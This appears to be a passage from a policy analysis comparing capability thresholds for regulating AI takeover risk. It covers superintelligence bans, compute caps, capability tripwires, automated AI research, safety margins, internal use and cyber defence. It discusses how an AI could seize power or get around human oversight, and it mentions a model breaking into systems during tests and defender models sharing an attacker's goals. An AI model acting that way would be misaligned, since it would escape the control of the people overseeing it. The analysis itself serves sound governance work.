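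The "cannot rule out" standard was useful because it led OpenAI to act when it could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold, 25 days before it was sure that Astra was above it. But OpenAI had not prepared well for the threshold. A commentary on the 2025 version of its framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't specified what it would do about Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still defining some of its security requirements that August, when the model already existed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts also questioned whether OpenAI had properly put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework required for heavy internal use of a model at the lower High level.

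### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The case for the ban assumes that superintelligence would be able to take over, that nobody yet knows how to control it, and that people could get most of the benefits of AI without it.

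One problem with banning only superintelligence is that nobody can test for it before it exists. A developer could train a model expecting it to fall short of superintelligence, and be wrong. Such a ban would also permit any AI that could take over despite being worse than people at some things.

MIRI's proposed treaty, published the following month, sets its limits far below the level of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitored smaller ones. Owners of AI chips would have to keep all but small groups of them where inspectors could check them. The treaty would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer, because better algorithms would otherwise make the compute limit useless.

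This is a consistent response to not knowing where the dangerous thresholds are, but it would stop many models that pose no danger of takeover. Models above the limit already exist, and a rival government that cheated could gain a large advantage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely.

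MIRI's plan addresses the point about rivals only if China joins and inspectors can detect violations. Amodei's point about safety is a weaker objection to the October statement, which would allow superintelligence once scientists broadly agreed with him. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the people who have to be convinced should be a company or the scientific community and the public.

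OpenAI has proposed something between a ban and no limit. In 2023, its *Governance of superintelligence* argued against applying its strictest proposals to technology far below superintelligence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

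This comes closer to a takeover threshold than a fixed level of intelligence would, because it depends on the people facing the AI. But OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, depends only on the model. It describes how well the model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicted everything perfectly would score 1.

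A model needs wide knowledge to predict text well, so low perplexity is a reasonable sign of general ability. But later training or better tools could make a model much better at hacking without lowering its perplexity, and a thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one. Constantin also notes that OpenAI didn't propose where to set the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company didn't.

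### Stopping at autonomous, general and intelligent systems

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would stop earlier, at systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks AI with only one or two of these can be very useful and still be a tool. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent in one field but does not act autonomously, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A system with all three could replace people instead of helping them, and would be much harder to control.

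The combination fits takeover well because an AI seizing power would have to pursue a plan by itself across many kinds of problem. It also covers AIs that can't beat the best humans at everything, which a ban on superintelligence would not. Aguirre would make developers more liable for harm as their systems became stronger in all three respects, and would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and running a system at 10^20 FLOP per second.

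The second limit is unusual because it restricts how many copies of an AI can run as well as how skilled they are. A system at the limit could run a million human-level copies if each needs 10^14 FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumes, or 100,000 if each needs 10^15, a common guess for the human brain. Both numbers are far below Karnofsky's 300 million, but a company might try to get around the limit by running several systems and claiming that they were separate.

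Thresholds are harder to set for the three qualities than for compute. Autonomy depends partly on the software around a model, so a customer can turn a harmless chatbot into an agent after the developer has passed every check. Current agents already have a good deal of all three qualities, and there is no obvious point at which "high" begins. Aguirre therefore uses compute limits to provide a clear line, but they may already be out of date. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Training compute for leading models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year, so if that growth continued, the largest models have probably passed 10^27 FLOP.

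A system with little generality could also be dangerous. An AI that was superb at hacking and worked alone would have two of the three qualities, and might cripple a country's power supply even if it could not rule the country. Aguirre's combination is a sensible warning sign for takeover, but it could come too late for the lower threshold that Sotala calls a major strategic advantage.

### Naming the dangerous capabilities

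Others would leave general intelligence out of the rules. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend tracking specific abilities, such as expert-level virology, hacking and autonomous AI research, instead of the vaguer idea of AGI. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2023 that the word "intelligence" often derails discussions of AI risk, because people disagree about what it means or associate it with consciousness. Krakovna prefers to talk about capabilities, which are the actual concern.

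Karnofsky has turned this into a method. A tripwire is an ability that would call for particular safeguards, and developers commit beforehand to delay any model that has it until those safeguards are ready. One example is the ability to help someone without much expertise make a biological weapon. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if a model has such an ability. Karnofsky published his list of tripwires in 2024. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, whose policy works in a similar way.

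This approach had the clearest practical effect in 2026, since OpenAI slowed down because of a named capability. A rule that applied only to AGI might not have stopped Astra, because Astra still fell short of Epoch's standard for ordinary employees.

The weakness of setting thresholds for specific abilities is that someone has to choose which abilities to list. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main dangers in April 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its framework five months later. Anthropic has no hacking threshold in its main table, though Claude has broken into other organizations' systems during tests. So three companies with access to much the same research disagree about which abilities need thresholds. An AI could also take over by a route that nobody had listed, or by combining several abilities that were each just below their thresholds.

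Krakovna expects abilities such as planning, deception and scientific research to develop together to some extent, even though an AI could have one without the others. If so, a model that was dangerous in an unlisted way would probably cross one of the listed thresholds at about the same time. Current AI's uneven abilities give some reason to doubt this, but an incomplete list can still be useful.

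Companies can also add thresholds to their lists as they learn more. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. But a company can also remove thresholds or change what it promises to do within a few weeks. Putting the thresholds in law would make them harder to weaken, but also slower to correct.

### Treating automated research as the main trigger

Rules could instead treat one capability, AI research, as more important than the rest. If AI automates AI research, every other dangerous ability could follow within months, inside a single company, before outsiders knew anything had changed. Anthropic gives a similar reason for testing AI research ability before abilities in other fields, saying that faster AI progress could very quickly bring on all the other threats in its policy.

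Amodei now wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent "full recursive self-improvement". Anthropic also suggested in its October roadmap that rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with rules about the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, also has a section on pacing recursive self-improvement.

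Measuring the trigger is difficult. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and further acceleration seems likely. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

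METR's October estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is almost exactly at this threshold. But the estimate was very uncertain, and it covered well-defined tasks, while the policy requires a doubling of progress in AI's overall capabilities. Analysts could easily disagree in good faith about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

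Outsiders are in a worse position, because companies have commercial reasons to keep the evidence secret. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring outside review when a model crosses the research threshold and the published risk report is heavily redacted. At least one independent reviewer must then see an almost complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic also says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and require less demanding safeguards. If safeguards increased in smaller steps, less would depend on whether a 1.9-fold speed-up counts as a doubling.

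A more basic objection is that AI may become dangerous before it can automate research. Astra reached the top of OpenAI's scale in hacking, but OpenAI made no such finding about its ability to do AI research. A system with uneven abilities might be capable of takeover while people still ran the laboratories, if it had good access and faced weak opposition. Automated research is therefore a good trigger for rules about speed, secrecy and oversight inside companies, but a poor replacement for thresholds on hacking or sabotage. Companies can use both kinds of threshold, as the three frameworks already do to different degrees.

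### Safety margins and use before release

A threshold has to be set below the dangerous level of capability, wherever that level is, because testers may miss some of a model's abilities, the model may improve before the next test, and safeguards take time to build. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to include a safety margin for uncertainties like these.

A simple example shows how wide the margin might have to be. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take people 160 hours, and a company tests its models every six months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 3.2 times between tests, so the company would have to act at about 50 hours to be sure of acting in time. If it then needed two more months to put safeguards in place, it would have to act at about 34 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months,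 it could wait until about 72 hours and still have those two months.

Nobody knows what level of capability is actually dangerous, and task length is only one part of capability, so a rule can't take its number from this example. But the example shows that a margin that was generous in February could be far too small by November. A wide margin also imposes expensive safeguards on models that turn out to be harmless, and companies have reason to argue for a narrower one.

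Many rules also depend on release, although an AI that takes over from inside a company may never have been released. The EU AI Act mainly applies when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI's governance framework covers models it has released and, in some cases, internal ones that might get around human oversight. SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its more advanced thresholds for AI research.

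Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. If research moved at double its usual pace, those 30 days would bring two months of progress at the usual pace, and at the 50-fold speed in *AI 2027* they would bring about four years. A deadline that works today would be almost useless when outsiders most needed the information, unless it became shorter as research sped up.

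Internal use also matters when a company holds a model back. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause reduces misuse by customers, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model for its own research. It also widens the gap between the models the company has and the models everyone else can examine.

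OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. Earlier checks suit takeover risk better than a single check before release, because a model can begin acting on real systems during training. But there will be less evidence to judge by during training, since nobody can fully test an unfinished model.

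### Raising the takeover threshold

All these rules are meant to keep AI below some level of capability. Governments and companies can also raise the level an AI would need for takeover by repairing software, protecting weapons and power stations, and limiting what AI can access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that there is now a "defender's window", in which AI gives people who protect computer systems a meaningful but perhaps temporary advantage. It recommends that governments give defenders advanced AI and require AI companies and their customers to secure the systems they control.

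Defences also work against human attackers, and they don't depend on a definition of AGI. They still help if a rival country ignores the rules or a model's weights have already leaked. But fixing only some flaws may help less than it seems to. Suppose a network has 1,000 unknown flaws, an attacking AI has an independent 1% chance of finding each, and one is enough to get in. If defenders fix 700, the AI still has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the remaining 300. Defenders would have to fix about 930 to cut that chance to half.

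Besides fixing flaws, defenders can divide a network so that one break-in doesn't expose everything, keep the most important equipment offline, and watch for intruders. These measures help even against flaws that nobody has found. They are less reliable against an AI that already has permission to work inside the network, which is why Anthropic counts access as part of its sabotage threshold.

Defenders will also depend more on AI. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If those models share the attacker's goals, using more of them could lower the takeover threshold instead of raising it. Companies could reduce this risk by using models from different developers and reserving the most important permissions for humans, though that would make the defence slower and more expensive.

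Better defences could justify looser limits on AI, as OpenAI's November proposal allows. But by the same logic, limits should tighten when defences get worse, for example when an army connects its weapons to a new model. None of the three company frameworks has a threshold that a model can cross only because the outside world has become easier to attack. Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest, since it takes account of a model's access.
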